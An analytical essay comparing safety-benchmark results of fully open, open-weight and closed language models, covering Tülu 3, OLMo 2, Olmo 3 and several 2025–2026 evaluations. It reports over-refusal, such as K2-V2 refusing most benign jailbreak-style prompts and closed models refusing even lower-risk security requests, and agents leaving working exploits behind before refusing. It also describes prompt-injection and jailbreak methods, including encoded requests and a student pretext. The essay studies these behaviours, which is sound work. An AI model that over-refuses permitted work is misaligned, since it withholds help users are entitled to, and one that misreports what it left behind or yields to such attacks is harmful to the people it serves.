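The scores show no consistent advantage for models with withheld recipes. When each of the three Tülu 3 models is compared with each of the four closed models, the Tülu 3 model is ahead in five of the twelve pairs and tied in one (Tülu 3 8B and GPT-4o mini). The Tülu 3 models average 86.8 and the closed models 84.2. Leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo as too old raises the closed average to 89.2, above that of the Tülu 3 models.

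Open-weight models with private recipes did no better as a group. Google's Gemma 2 9B averaged 75.5 and Mistral's Ministral 8B 56.2, against 85.5 for Tülu 3 8B. Meta's 70B assistant reached only 76.5, though it was built on the same base model as Tülu 3 70B. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to Tülu 3 70B.

Inferring undisclosed know-how from the safety gap requires closed models to score higher than fully open ones. That was not true in general in 2024, but the best closed models in the comparison did score about 4 points higher than the finished Tülu 3 models. The 4-point gap depends on using the finished models, since an earlier checkpoint of the 70B model averaged 94.4 before later training stages lowered its score.

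The safety results also allowed only a rough comparison in 2024 with four closed models from two companies. Of these, only GPT-4o was a full-size flagship, while Haiku and GPT-4o mini were the small, cheap models in their families. The results omit Anthropic's larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was available and which the Tülu 3 team used to write Python answers for its training data. They also omit OpenAI's o1 reasoning models and all of Google's closed models.

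## Do the open scores hold up on tests the developers did not tune for?

Tülu 3 came within about 4 points of the best closed models of 2024 on six tests that its developers tracked throughout the project. They kept the data mixes and settings that raised those scores, so part of a high score may come from fitting the tests. A held-out test helps show how large that part is.

Neither Tülu 3 nor its successor OLMo 2 had a held-out test for safety. Olmo 3 has four, but only one is informative about jailbreaks. On that test, Olmo 3's assistants still beat every open-weight assistant of similar size that Ai2 tested, but their lead was only about half as large as on the six familiar tests.

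### What held-out tests revealed about Tülu 3's other skills

Lambert and colleagues split their tests into a development suite, which guided their decisions, and an unseen suite, which they did not use until the models were finished. The unseen suite covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following but, as they acknowledge, includes no safety tests.

Tülu 3 70B led Meta's own 70B assistant, which has the same base model, by 1.2 points on the eleven development scores for skills other than safety (75.1 against 73.9). On the unseen suite, Meta's assistant led by 4.1 points (51.3 against 47.2).

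The sharpest reversal was in mathematics. Tülu 3 70B led by 6.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems the team used during development, but trailed by 12.6 points on DeepMind Mathematics, which the team had held out. The team suspects the model picked up a habit of writing LaTeX, a typesetting notation, from MATH, where answers often have to use it. The model wrote LaTeX even when not asked to, which interfered with its reasoning and with the program that extracted its answers.

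Lambert and colleagues still conclude that their recipe generalises well, because Tülu 3's scores on unseen tests usually fall between those of Meta's assistant and Hermes 3, another assistant trained from the same base models. That seems fair, but Tülu 3's small lead over Meta's assistant did not hold on the unseen tests. Its lead on safety was much larger (88.3 against 76.5), but the team had no unseen test that could confirm it.

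### The judge, two of the tests and the training data share an origin

Overfitting is a bigger worry for safety than for mathematics because Ai2 researchers and their collaborators produced so much of the safety work. They made WildGuard, the judge model; WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, two of the six tests; and CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, the three collections behind Tülu 3's safety training. WildGuard also trained on WildGuardMix, so the judge and the model it grades share some training prompts.

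This is not improper. Few groups publish safety data, and Ai2 published some of the best. But a model trained on WildJailbreak has seen tens of thousands of prompts disguised in the same way as those in WildJailbreakTest, and it has learned roughly the same standard for refusals that the judge applies. Lambert and colleagues note that WildGuard and WildJailbreak are popular training datasets, and say they test on fresh answers to the test-set prompts. That guards against memorised prompts but not against similarity between the training and test data.

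The per-test scores are consistent with this concern. Tülu 3 70B beat Meta's 70B assistant by an average of 22.3 points on the two Ai2 tests and 6.5 points on the other four. It scored 12.3 points lower than Meta's assistant on Do-Anything-Now.

### What the contamination check can and cannot catch

Lambert and colleagues did look for test prompts in their training data. Their rule has three steps:

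1. Compare each test prompt with each training prompt, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A test token counts as a match if it belongs to a run of eight consecutive tokens that also appears in the training prompt.
2. Flag the test prompt if more than 50% of its tokens match the same training prompt.
3. Treat a training set as contaminated if it overlaps in this way with more than 2% of the prompts in any test.

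The team dropped every training set that overlapped with an unseen test. When a set overlapped with a development test, they dropped it if that didn't hurt performance much, and otherwise removed only the matching prompts. For the safety tests, they removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 5.4% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

The rule catches copies, including those with small changes such as different numbers in a mathematics problem, but it misses even light paraphrases. If every eighth token of a 40-token test prompt is replaced, the longest intact run is seven tokens, so the rule finds no match even though 35 of the 40 tokens are the same. A training prompt that copies exactly half of a test prompt also passes, since the rule requires more than half. Because of the 2% threshold, a training set could contain as many as 44 of the 2,210 WildJailbreakTest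 prompts without counting as contaminated.

The team tried a method that compares meaning instead of wording, which could in principle find paraphrases, but gave it up because they could not tell paraphrases from prompts merely on the same topic. That distinction is especially hard to draw for jailbreaks. The WildJailbreak training prompts come from the same project as WildJailbreakTest, and two prompts can share a request and a tactic without sharing eight tokens in a row.

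The opposite worry, familiar from the 2024 scores, is that closed models trained on the tests. Lambert and colleagues' warning about their unseen tests concerns Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3, but it applies equally to closed models and the public safety tests. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had been as weak as Tülu 3 70B on Do-Anything-Now and had memorized those 300 prompts, its average would have risen by $(100 - 67.7)/6 = 5.4$ points, more than its lead of 3.5. There is no evidence that this happened.

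### OLMo 2: the same recipe on a different base model

One way to check a recipe is to apply it to another model. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to base models that Ai2 had trained from scratch on public data, so OLMo 2 is fully open from the first training step.

The developers changed some details. They used only models with permissive licences to write answers for the preference data, and needed much higher learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) than for Llama 3.1. GPT-4o still judged the preference pairs, and the six safety tests had the same settings as in Tülu 3.

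| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

The recipe clearly carries over, since every model scores between 93 and 95 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whatever its size or origin. Even the 1B model scores 93.2. Every model's final score is lower than its score after SFT. The 7B model lost only 1.3 points, while the 32B model lost 7.9, most of it in the last stage, RLVR. Walsh and colleagues trained the 1B and 32B models with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a slightly different SFT mix than the other two sizes. These two models also lost the most during RLVR, but with only two models in each group, it is hard to say why.

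The final OLMo 2 7B scored 93.3, slightly above Claude 3.5 Haiku (91.8) and GPT-4o (90.9) in Ai2's earlier runs. Sampling error could explain both differences, so it is safer to treat the three as level. They are more likely level because OLMo 2's public recipe suits these six tests particularly well than because a 7-billion-parameter model has caught up with the closed models on safety. Walsh and colleagues could not check this because they reused Tülu 3's suite of unseen tests, which has no safety test.

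Fully open models do not all score high. In tests by Walsh and colleagues, the fully open OLMo 2 1B averaged 87.6, while SmolLM2 1.7B, also fully open, averaged 52.4. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 1B scored 87.2. The 35.2-point gap between the two fully open models is about ten times Haiku's lead over Tülu 3 70B.

### Olmo 3 adds four held-out tests

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added four safety tests that they had not used during training. They chose tests that other developers commonly report, and the four measure quite different things.

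- **StrongReject** has 2,294 prompts that ask for forbidden content, using 37 jailbreak techniques or none. It measures jailbreak resistance. The judge is a small model that the benchmark's own creators trained, so neither the prompts nor the judge come from Ai2.
- **Toxigen** has 1,400 prompts, each of which lists ten toxic sentences about a demographic group and invites the model to add more. This does bear on refusal, but almost every model scores 100, so it cannot separate them.
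- **WMDP** has 734 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build weapons. The score is the share that the model gets wrong. This is mostly a test of knowledge, and a model that knows less looks safer.
- **BBQ** has 4,482 multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. It measures bias and reading comprehension, not refusal.

None of the four checks for over-refusal.

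The table gives the scores of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace, and of similar assistants. Ettinger and colleagues publish the scores for each development test separately, and the six-test averages here are calculated from those scores. They confirm that the harmful and benign parts of WildJailbreakTest count equally.

| Model | Type | Six-test average | StrongReject | WMDP | BBQ accuracy |
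|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Fully open | 91.1 | 89.4 | 51.6 | 74.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Fully open | 87.6 | 88.1 | 45.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Open-weight | 78.4 | 83.5 | 35.8 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 3 VL 8B | Open-weight | 77.7 | 85.3 | 35.6 | 87.9 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Open-weight | 74.3 | 82.0 | 46.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open-weight | 73.4 | 78.2 | 41.3 | 88.5 |
| Apertus 8B | Fully open | 71.1 | 76.9 | 48.5 | 73.4 |

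The older OLMo 2 ranks first on WMDP and the two Qwen 3 models rank last, as one would expect if the test measures how little a model knows. Averaging the four held-out tests would therefore be misleading. The average would show Olmo 3 falling by more than 9 points from the development tests and Qwen 3 8B by less than 2, mainly because Qwen 3 does much better on BBQ, which doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

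Olmo 3's six-test averages are not exactly comparable with Tülu 3's, because the Olmo 3 evaluation allowed randomness in the models' answers, averaged three runs, and used only the 749 jailbreak-style prompts in WildGuardTest. Three models appear in both sets of results, and each scores lower in the newer one: OLMo 2 7B by 2.2 points, OLMo 2 32B by 1.7 and Qwen 2.5 7B by 1.6. If Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct was affected similarly, its average of 89.5 would be about 91 under the old settings, close to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

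### How much of the lead survives on StrongReject?

The seven models rank in almost the same order on StrongReject as on the six-test average, with only the two Qwen 3 models changing places. StrongReject uses different prompts and a different judge, so this is good evidence that the Ai2 models resist jailbreaks better than these competitors and that the difference is not an artifact of WildGuard.

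The margins are smaller on StrongReject, though. Olmo 3 7B leads the five models from other developers by an average of 6.9 points there, compared with 12.6 on the six development tests. Those five all score 5 to 8 points higher on StrongReject than on the development tests, while Olmo 3 gains half a point. OLMo 2 7B, which scores highest on the development tests, is the only model whose score drops.

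The lead also shrinks among the larger models. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct beats six assistants from other developers by an average of 11.2 points on the development tests but by only 5.6 on StrongReject. Its lead over its closest rival, Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 32B, falls from 3.8 points to 1.5, which is small enough to be sampling error.

Tuning to the tests is one explanation. Another is that a model scoring 88 has less room to rise than one scoring 74. StrongReject also gives partial credit on a 1-to-5 scale, which could narrow the gaps between scores. That may have happened among the larger models, where the other developers' assistants are 17 points apart on the development tests and 9 on StrongReject. It didn't happen among the smaller ones, where the spread is about 7 points on the development tests and 8 on StrongReject.

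Splitting the development tests by origin gives a more specific sign of tuning. Olmo 3 7B leads Qwen 3 8B by an average of 18.1 points on the two Ai2 tests and 4.8 on the other four, and by 4.6 on the held-out test, StrongReject. Olmo 3 32B leads Qwen 3 32B by 12.7, 5.6 and 4.8 points respectively. For both models, the four tests from elsewhere predict the held-out lead well, and the two Ai2 tests overstate it.

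This pattern holds against all six Qwen assistants in the comparison but reverses against Granite, Gemma and Apertus. Olmo's lead over those models is larger on the tests from elsewhere, mostly because they do very badly on Do-Anything-Now, where Gemma 3 27B, for instance, scores 30.7. So shared origin probably inflates Olmo 3's lead, but it doesn't account for all of it.

StrongReject scores also support the finding that later training stages weaken jailbreak resistance. Olmo 3 7B Instruct scores 93.5 after SFT, 89.2 after preference tuning and 88.1 at the end of training. In exchange, the model makes fewer needless refusals, answering 98.0% of benign jailbreak-style prompts, up from 88.1%.

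### Reasoning models, and one that refuses too much

Ai2 also trained Think versions of Olmo 3, which write out their reasoning before they answer and are much less safe by these measures. Olmo 3 7B Think averages 70.7 on the six tests, 17 points below the Instruct version, and refuses only 23.4% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts. Its training did include safety examples, since about 90,000 safety prompts from the same three Ai2 collections remained in the reasoning data after filtering.

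Here Olmo's advantage doesn't consistently shrink on the held-out test, StrongReject. The 7B Think model leads Qwen 3 8B in reasoning mode by 2.4 points on the development tests and by 5.6 on StrongReject. It trails Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 by 1.4 points on the development tests and by 6.6 on StrongReject.

The 32B Think model's average score rose from 68.8 in Olmo 3 to 83.6 in Olmo 3.1, and its StrongReject score rose from 80.8 to 90.5. Ettinger and colleagues say version 3.1 came from longer reinforcement learning. The gain on a test they had not tuned for suggests that the improvement is real, but the model also became somewhat more reluctant to answer benign jailbreak-style prompts, answering 92.3% of them, down from 99.7%.

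K2-V2 70B, a fully open model from the LLM360 project, has the highest average in that comparison, 88.5. It refuses 99.6% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreakTest and 94.3% of the benign ones, so it seems to refuse almost anything written like a jailbreak. It still scores 87.9 on XSTest, so it does not refuse everything. It also has the highest StrongReject score in the group, 90.7, because that test contains no harmless prompts. Across all ten tests, only the 250 benign prompts in WildJailbreakTest expose this over-refusal, and they come from Ai2 and belong to the development suite.

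Olmo 3's Instruct models don't have this fault. The 7B and 32B versions answer 98.0% and 98.8% of those benign prompts and score about 93 on XSTest. But no held-out evidence supports this, and over-refusal is easier to tune for, since a team can get to know 250 prompts well.

### What this does to the gap with closed models

Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3 only with open-weight and fully open models, so the gap to closed models on held-out tests has to be inferred. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct lost 2.2 points of its lead over its closest rival on StrongReject, and 5.6 points of its average lead over all six rivals. If Tülu 3 70B had lost as much against Claude 3.5 Haiku, its 3.5-point deficit would have grown to roughly 6 to 9 points.

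That guess assumes that Anthropic did not tune Haiku to the same public tests, which outsiders cannot check. It also assumes that Haiku had as much room to improve as the open-weight models did, which is doubtful because Haiku already averaged 91.8. Still, the held-out scores and the shared origin of the tests both suggest that the development scores understate the gap, at least for 2024.

Ai2 ran all of these tests itself, including those on other developers' models. For Apertus, this is an outside test of a fully open model, and the scores are unflattering. The 8B version averages 71.1 and the 70B version 77.2, with StrongReject scores of 76.9 and 81.2. Both models date from 2025 and are older than Xu and colleagues' Apertus 1.5. The Olmo models did better, but on a suite that their own developers had assembled. In a fairer comparison, a team that had built none of the models would test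 Olmo, Apertus and current closed models on StrongReject and a new set of harmless prompts.

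## How large is the gap against the frontier models of 2025 and 2026?

Four evaluations published between September 2025 and November 2026 test recent models' refusals or their resistance to attacks. Three cover both closed and open-weight models, and the fourth covers only open-weight models. None includes a fully open model.

The four evaluations compare one private recipe with another, as a comparison of Llama with GPT would, so they cannot measure what a developer gives up by publishing its recipe. They do help with the simpler question of whether closed models are safer at all, but the answer and the size of the gap vary from test to test.

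### Attacks on AI agents

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, files and payment services. They built simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and sorted the tasks into 14 domains.

In a direct attack, the user asks the agent to do something harmful, usually under a pretext. In an indirect attack, the user is innocent, but someone else has planted instructions in an email, a file or a tool's description. A program checks whether the harm happened, for example whether money left an account, so the scores don't depend on a judge model. The suite has 1,878 direct attacks, 1,998 indirect attacks and 2,806 ordinary tasks without an attack.

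Every agent also needs a harness, the software that passes instructions to the model and carries out its tool calls. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded (lower is better) and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Harness | Model | Type | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | Closed | 51.0 | 40.0 | 85.3 |
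| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 58.8 | 46.7 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 46.5 | 28.5 | 36.2 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 26.9 | 25.2 | 80.8 |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 47.9 | 55.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 28.9 | 17.7 | 86.3 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 38.6 | 35.6 | 78.5 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 59.6 | 41.7 | 83.3 |

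Chen and colleagues write of a "persistent gap" in safety between open-weight and proprietary models. Their evidence is that direct attacks on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded 70.0% of the time and indirect ones 32.8%. These figures cover only one of the 14 domains, tasks on a computer's file system, and the closed models' results there are mixed:

| Model and harness, file-system tasks | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
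|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 84.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 83.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 73.5 | 59.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI Agents SDK | 70.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 33.7 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 26.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 24.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 22.6 | 17.6 |

Chen and colleagues say that gpt-oss-120b is weaker than every proprietary model, including GPT-5.2 in the same harness. But in their results, it did better than both GPT models in that harness and better than Gemini. The only closed models clearly ahead of it were the Claude models, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 when run in OpenClaw.

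The results also don't show that gpt-oss-120b is safer than GPT-5.4. An attack counts as a success only if the agent fully achieves the harmful goal, and gpt-oss-120b often fails to complete tasks. It completed 4.2% of the ordinary tasks in customer relationship management and none in travel booking. In telecom, where it is nearly as competent as GPT-5.4 (65.0% of ordinary tasks completed, compared with 71.8%), indirect attacks succeeded 53.1% of the time against it and 20.8% against GPT-5.4. But on Windows tasks, where the two are also fairly close in competence, direct attacks succeeded less often against gpt-oss-120b (33.3%) than against GPT-5.4 (47.9%). Incompetence therefore explains some of its resistance, but probably not all.

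DeepSeek V4 Pro allows a fairer comparison and provides the best evidence in DTap for an open-weight gap. In OpenClaw it completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so it was about as able as they were to carry out an attacker's instructions. Direct attacks succeeded against it 21 percentage points more often than against GPT-5.2 and 31 points more often than against GPT-5.5. For indirect attacks the differences were 6 and 24 points.

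Chen and colleagues' method of creating attacks probably makes the OpenAI models look worse than they are. An automated attacker had up to ten attempts to refine each attack, usually against an agent running GPT-5.1, and the team then replayed the successful attacks against every agent. Models closely related to GPT-5.1 presumably share some of its weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst on direct attacks even though nobody had tuned them against it.

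The harness matters about as much as the model. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's harness to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks from 58.8% to 38.6%. That 20-point drop is almost as large as the gap by which DeepSeek trails GPT-5.2. In the overall comparison, Chen and colleagues ran Claude only in Anthropic's harness and Gemini only in Google's, so it is unclear how much of Claude's good result comes from the model.

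These differences appear only when the harmful requests are disguised. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the harmful file-system instructions in plain words, every model they tested, including gpt-oss-120b, refused every time.

### When jailbreaks make a model look safer

Maple and colleagues tested eight models for the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, all of them open-weight. They postponed testing closed models partly because companies' terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing and partly because prompts are harder to keep secret once they are sent to a company's service. Their results therefore can't be used to measure the gap between open and closed models, but they show how much models with private recipes differ from one another.

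The team sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first in plain words and then inside known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for the kinds of harm that models handle best in plain requests. For violent crime, the unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and for indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%.

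Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, and the unsafe share for gpt-oss-120b rose by only 3.3 percentage points. Maple and colleagues call this rise the resilience gap, so the first three models have negative gaps. A negative gap can have several causes, only some of them favorable.

One is a tendency to refuse anything written like a jailbreak. The benchmark has no harmless prompts, so it can't distinguish this tendency from real robustness.

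Another possible explanation is that the model or the judge failed to understand the disguised text. Encoded text and similar tricks drew unsafe answers only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role-play and templates, which fits this explanation. But the three models with negative gaps are among the larger ones in the panel, and larger models are less likely to be confused by an encoding.

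The choice of requests also affects the gap. Maple and colleagues kept only those that at least two of 12 screening models had answered unsafely in plain form. This helps ensure that the requests are hazardous, but it also selects for plain wording that gets past some models. That raises the rate of unsafe answers without a jailbreak and leaves less room for a jailbreak to increase it. A model that answered a fifth of all requests unsafely both with and without a jailbreak would have a gap of zero.

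Finally, the plain condition has only 264 answers per model. If a model's unsafe share is near the average of 11%, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so a gap of 3.3 points like gpt-oss-120b's could be due to chance. Maple and colleagues say their results do not show which explanation is right.

A negative gap here does not necessarily mean that a model is robust in general. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a negative gap, but direct attacks in DTap succeeded more often against it than against any other agent. Old jailbreaks sent to a chatbot and tuned attacks on an agent with tools are evidently quite different tests, and a model can pass one and fail the other.

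### Which is better, refusing too much or too little?

The clearest contrast between closed and open-weight models comes from computer security. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) collected 430 pieces of software with known flaws. For each one, separate requests asked the model to find and explain the flaw (analysis), write a proof of concept showing that it can be triggered, and write an exploit that uses it for an attack. The resulting 1,290 requests went to each of ten models, seven closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic and three open-weight ones from Chinese developers.

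Some proofs of concept only crash a program, while others already run an attacker's commands. Three security researchers graded each on a scale from 1 to 4 for how far it takes an attacker towards a working attack. Saebo and colleagues checked the scale by giving finished proofs of concept to two of the open-weight models and asking for exploits. With a level 4 proof of concept, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one.

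They count the analysis requests and the 157 proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2 as safe to help with, for a total of 587 safe requests. They count the other 273 proofs of concept and all 430 exploits as risky, for a total of 703.

Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the 157 lower-risk ones. They were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Among the open-weight models, GLM 5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 5, and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused 10.

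To compare such different behaviour, Saebo and colleagues define refusal quality as

$$\text{share of safe requests answered} + \text{share of risky requests refused} - 1$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. This is a better measure than the six-test average, where refusing everything earns about 82 out of 100. GLM 5.3 refused nothing, so it scores exactly 0. The other two open-weight models refused a few requests, and neither scores above 0.02. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.724, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.555 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.554. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.376 because it also refused many requests for analysis.

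By this measure the closed models behave better, and moving the line between safe and risky doesn't change that. A rule of helping with every analysis and refusing everything else requires no judgement. It scores 1 if all proofs of concept count as risky, 0.5 if none do, and 0.733 at the line Saebo and colleagues chose. A model that never refuses scores 0 in each case.

But 0.733 is also higher than any model's score in the test. The best closed model did slightly worse than this rule, which ignores what the proof of concept can do. The two closed models that answered some of these requests were poor at telling lower-risk proofs of concept from higher-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 3.8% of the lower-risk ones and 12.8% of the higher-risk ones, the largest increase of any model. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk ones (93.0%) than of the higher-risk ones (75.8%).

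The measure also leaves out what happens after a refusal. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and according to Saebo and colleagues, frontier agents then refused to help the company with critical defensive work. Hugging Face switched to open-weight models, and attackers can do the same. On the risky tasks whose results Saebo and colleagues could check automatically, the open-weight models succeeded 59% to 64% of the time, so a refusal from GPT-6 Astra stops only those who can't or won't use GLM 5.3. Refusals by the strongest closed models may still deny attackers capability they can't get elsewhere, since Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the checkable safe tasks it agreed to do.

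So the closed models behave better on exploits and the more dangerous proofs of concept, and the open-weight models behave better on the 157 lower-risk ones. Neither group shows much sign of weighing each request.

A few weaknesses make the exact scores less certain. Saebo and colleagues ran each model once. Any two of their researchers agreed 82.4% of the time on which side of the line a proof of concept fell, so many borderline cases could have gone the other way. In 12 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra left a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace before refusing, and these still count as refusals. When the user claimed to be a student with a lab assignment, GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8% on a set of 50 tasks, while the rates for GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely changed.

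This gap probably has little to do with know-how. Training on public data taught Tülu 3 to refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, so the developers of GLM and MiMo could surely have taught their models to refuse a request for an exploit. They seem to have decided against it, or not to have made it a priority. Among the closed models, 99.5% of the refusals came from the provider's filters or from a switch to another model, so they are almost no evidence of how OpenAI and Anthropic train their models.

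### Models from one company can be further apart than open and closed

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measure whether a model sticks to its assigned job. They gave each model 21 roles, such as a bank's help desk or a medical scheduler, with written rules about which questions to answer. They then asked it questions that belonged to the role and off-topic ones, which were mostly multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They also used a language model to rewrite the off-topic questions so that they looked on-topic.

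The score is the harmonic mean of the share of on-topic questions that the model answers and the share of off-topic questions that it refuses, so it is low if either share is low. The off-topic questions are harmless, so the score measures how well the model follows the operator's rules and gives little information about how it handles dangerous requests.

| Developer | Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score |
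|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (closed) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.1 |
| Google (closed) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 |
| OpenAI (closed) | GPT-5 | 89.0 | GPT-4o mini | 77.1 |
| OpenAI (open-weight) | gpt-oss-120b | 73.3 | gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 |

The two Claude models are 37.4 points apart, while the best open-weight score that Lei and colleagues highlight, 80.0 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, is only 17.5 points behind Claude Opus 4.1. Their detailed results include a higher open-weight score, 88.6 for Qwen 3 30B with reasoning mode on, which is 8.8 points behind.

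Anthropic made both Claude models and withheld the recipe for both, so secrecy cannot explain why one is so much better. Age may explain part of the difference, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is older. But the two Gemini models belong to the same generation and still differ by 17.2 points, probably because of their size and the effort a company puts into its flagship. A fully open model that trailed Claude Opus 4.1 by 17 points on this test would be about as far behind as Google's small model is behind its large one.

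Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest average on the six safety tests of any closed model in Ai2's 2024 comparison, but here it has the lowest score of the six closed models. It refused 7.9% of the plain off-topic questions and 78.0% of the disguised ones. The disguise made it more likely to refuse, which is the same pattern as a negative resilience gap. A test with only disguised questions would have made Haiku look quite strict.

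### gpt-oss: one developer, two kinds of model

OpenAI sells access to its closed GPT models and also lets anyone download gpt-oss. This makes gpt-oss a useful test case, because OpenAI could draw on the same knowledge of safety training for both. If withheld know-how is the main reason closed models are safer, gpt-oss should be nearly as safe as the closed GPT models and noticeably safer than most other open-weight models.

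gpt-oss-120b does neither consistently. On OffTopicEval, it scores 15.7 points below GPT-5 and 3.7 below GPT-4o mini. Among the larger open-weight models, it scores higher than Microsoft's Phi-4 (70.3) and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (53.9) but lower than Qwen 3 235B (77.8) and Mistral's model. In the MLCommons benchmark, it became slightly less safe under attack, while three models from other companies did not. In DTap, attacks succeeded against it less often than against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 in the same harness, but it also failed to complete most ordinary tasks, so the lower rate is hard to attribute to safety training.

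This has several possible explanations. OpenAI may have used only part of its know-how for gpt-oss, since anyone who downloads a model can study its behaviour and train another model on its answers. Outsiders cannot check this because the recipe is private. The closed GPT models may also be larger and more capable, which probably helps them follow an operator's rules. And gpt-oss runs without the filters OpenAI puts around its own service.

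Whichever reading is right, the 15.7-point gap is between two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI had the knowledge to do better with gpt-oss. So if a fully open model trailed GPT-5 by a similar margin, that alone would not show that its developers lacked something OpenAI knows.

gpt-oss could also support a better experiment than any of these four. Researchers can run it and a fully open model such as Olmo 3 on their own machines, with the same prompts, the same judge and no company's filters in the way. That would compare OpenAI's private recipe with a public one much more directly than a test of GPT-5 can. The two base models would still differ, so a gap in OpenAI's favour could come from pretraining as easily as from safety training.

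## How much of the gap comes from the strength of the base model?

A closed model and a fully open one differ in their base models as well as their safety recipes. If a stronger base model changes safety scores by itself, part of any gap does not come from what either developer knows about safety training.

### Why a stronger base could help or hurt

Suppose a user writes a harmful request in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A weak model can't read it and replies with nonsense. A stronger model can read it, and either recognises the harm and refuses, or answers.

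The effect on the score depends on what the judge counts. Most of Ai2's six tests count refusals, so the nonsense reply fails, and a model that learns to read the code can only gain on that prompt. In a test that counts harmful answers, the nonsense reply passes, so the same improvement can only make the result worse. Two tests could therefore give opposite results on whether the stronger model is safer, even if neither judge makes a mistake.

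Jailbreaking a strong model may also be more useful to an attacker, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

### The score as a function of two things

Leaving filters aside, write a model's safety score as $f(r, b)$, where $r$ is the recipe and $b$ the base model. With $c$ for closed and $o$ for open, the gap is

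$$f(r_c,b_c) - f(r_o,b_o) = \underbrace{f(r_c,b_o) - f(r_o,b_o)}_{\text{change of recipe}} + \underbrace{f(r_c,b_c) - f(r_c,b_o)}_{\text{change of base}}$$

The argument from the gap depends on the first difference, which is how much the closed recipe would add on the open developer's base. Comparing two finished models gives only the sum of the two differences. Separating them requires $f(r_c,b_o)$, the score of a closed recipe on an open base, which outsiders can't measure because they don't have the recipe.

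The next best option is to look at cases where several developers used the same base model or one developer used several. Meta's Llama 3.1 base models are useful for this because three developers built assistants on them. Lambert and colleagues ran all three developers' assistants on the six safety tests.

| Recipe | 8B base | 70B base | 405B base | Spread across bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (public) | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 2.8 |
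| Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta) | 75.2 | 76.5 | 86.8 | 11.6 |
| Hermes 3 (Nous Research) | – | 57.9 | 65.8 | 7.9 |
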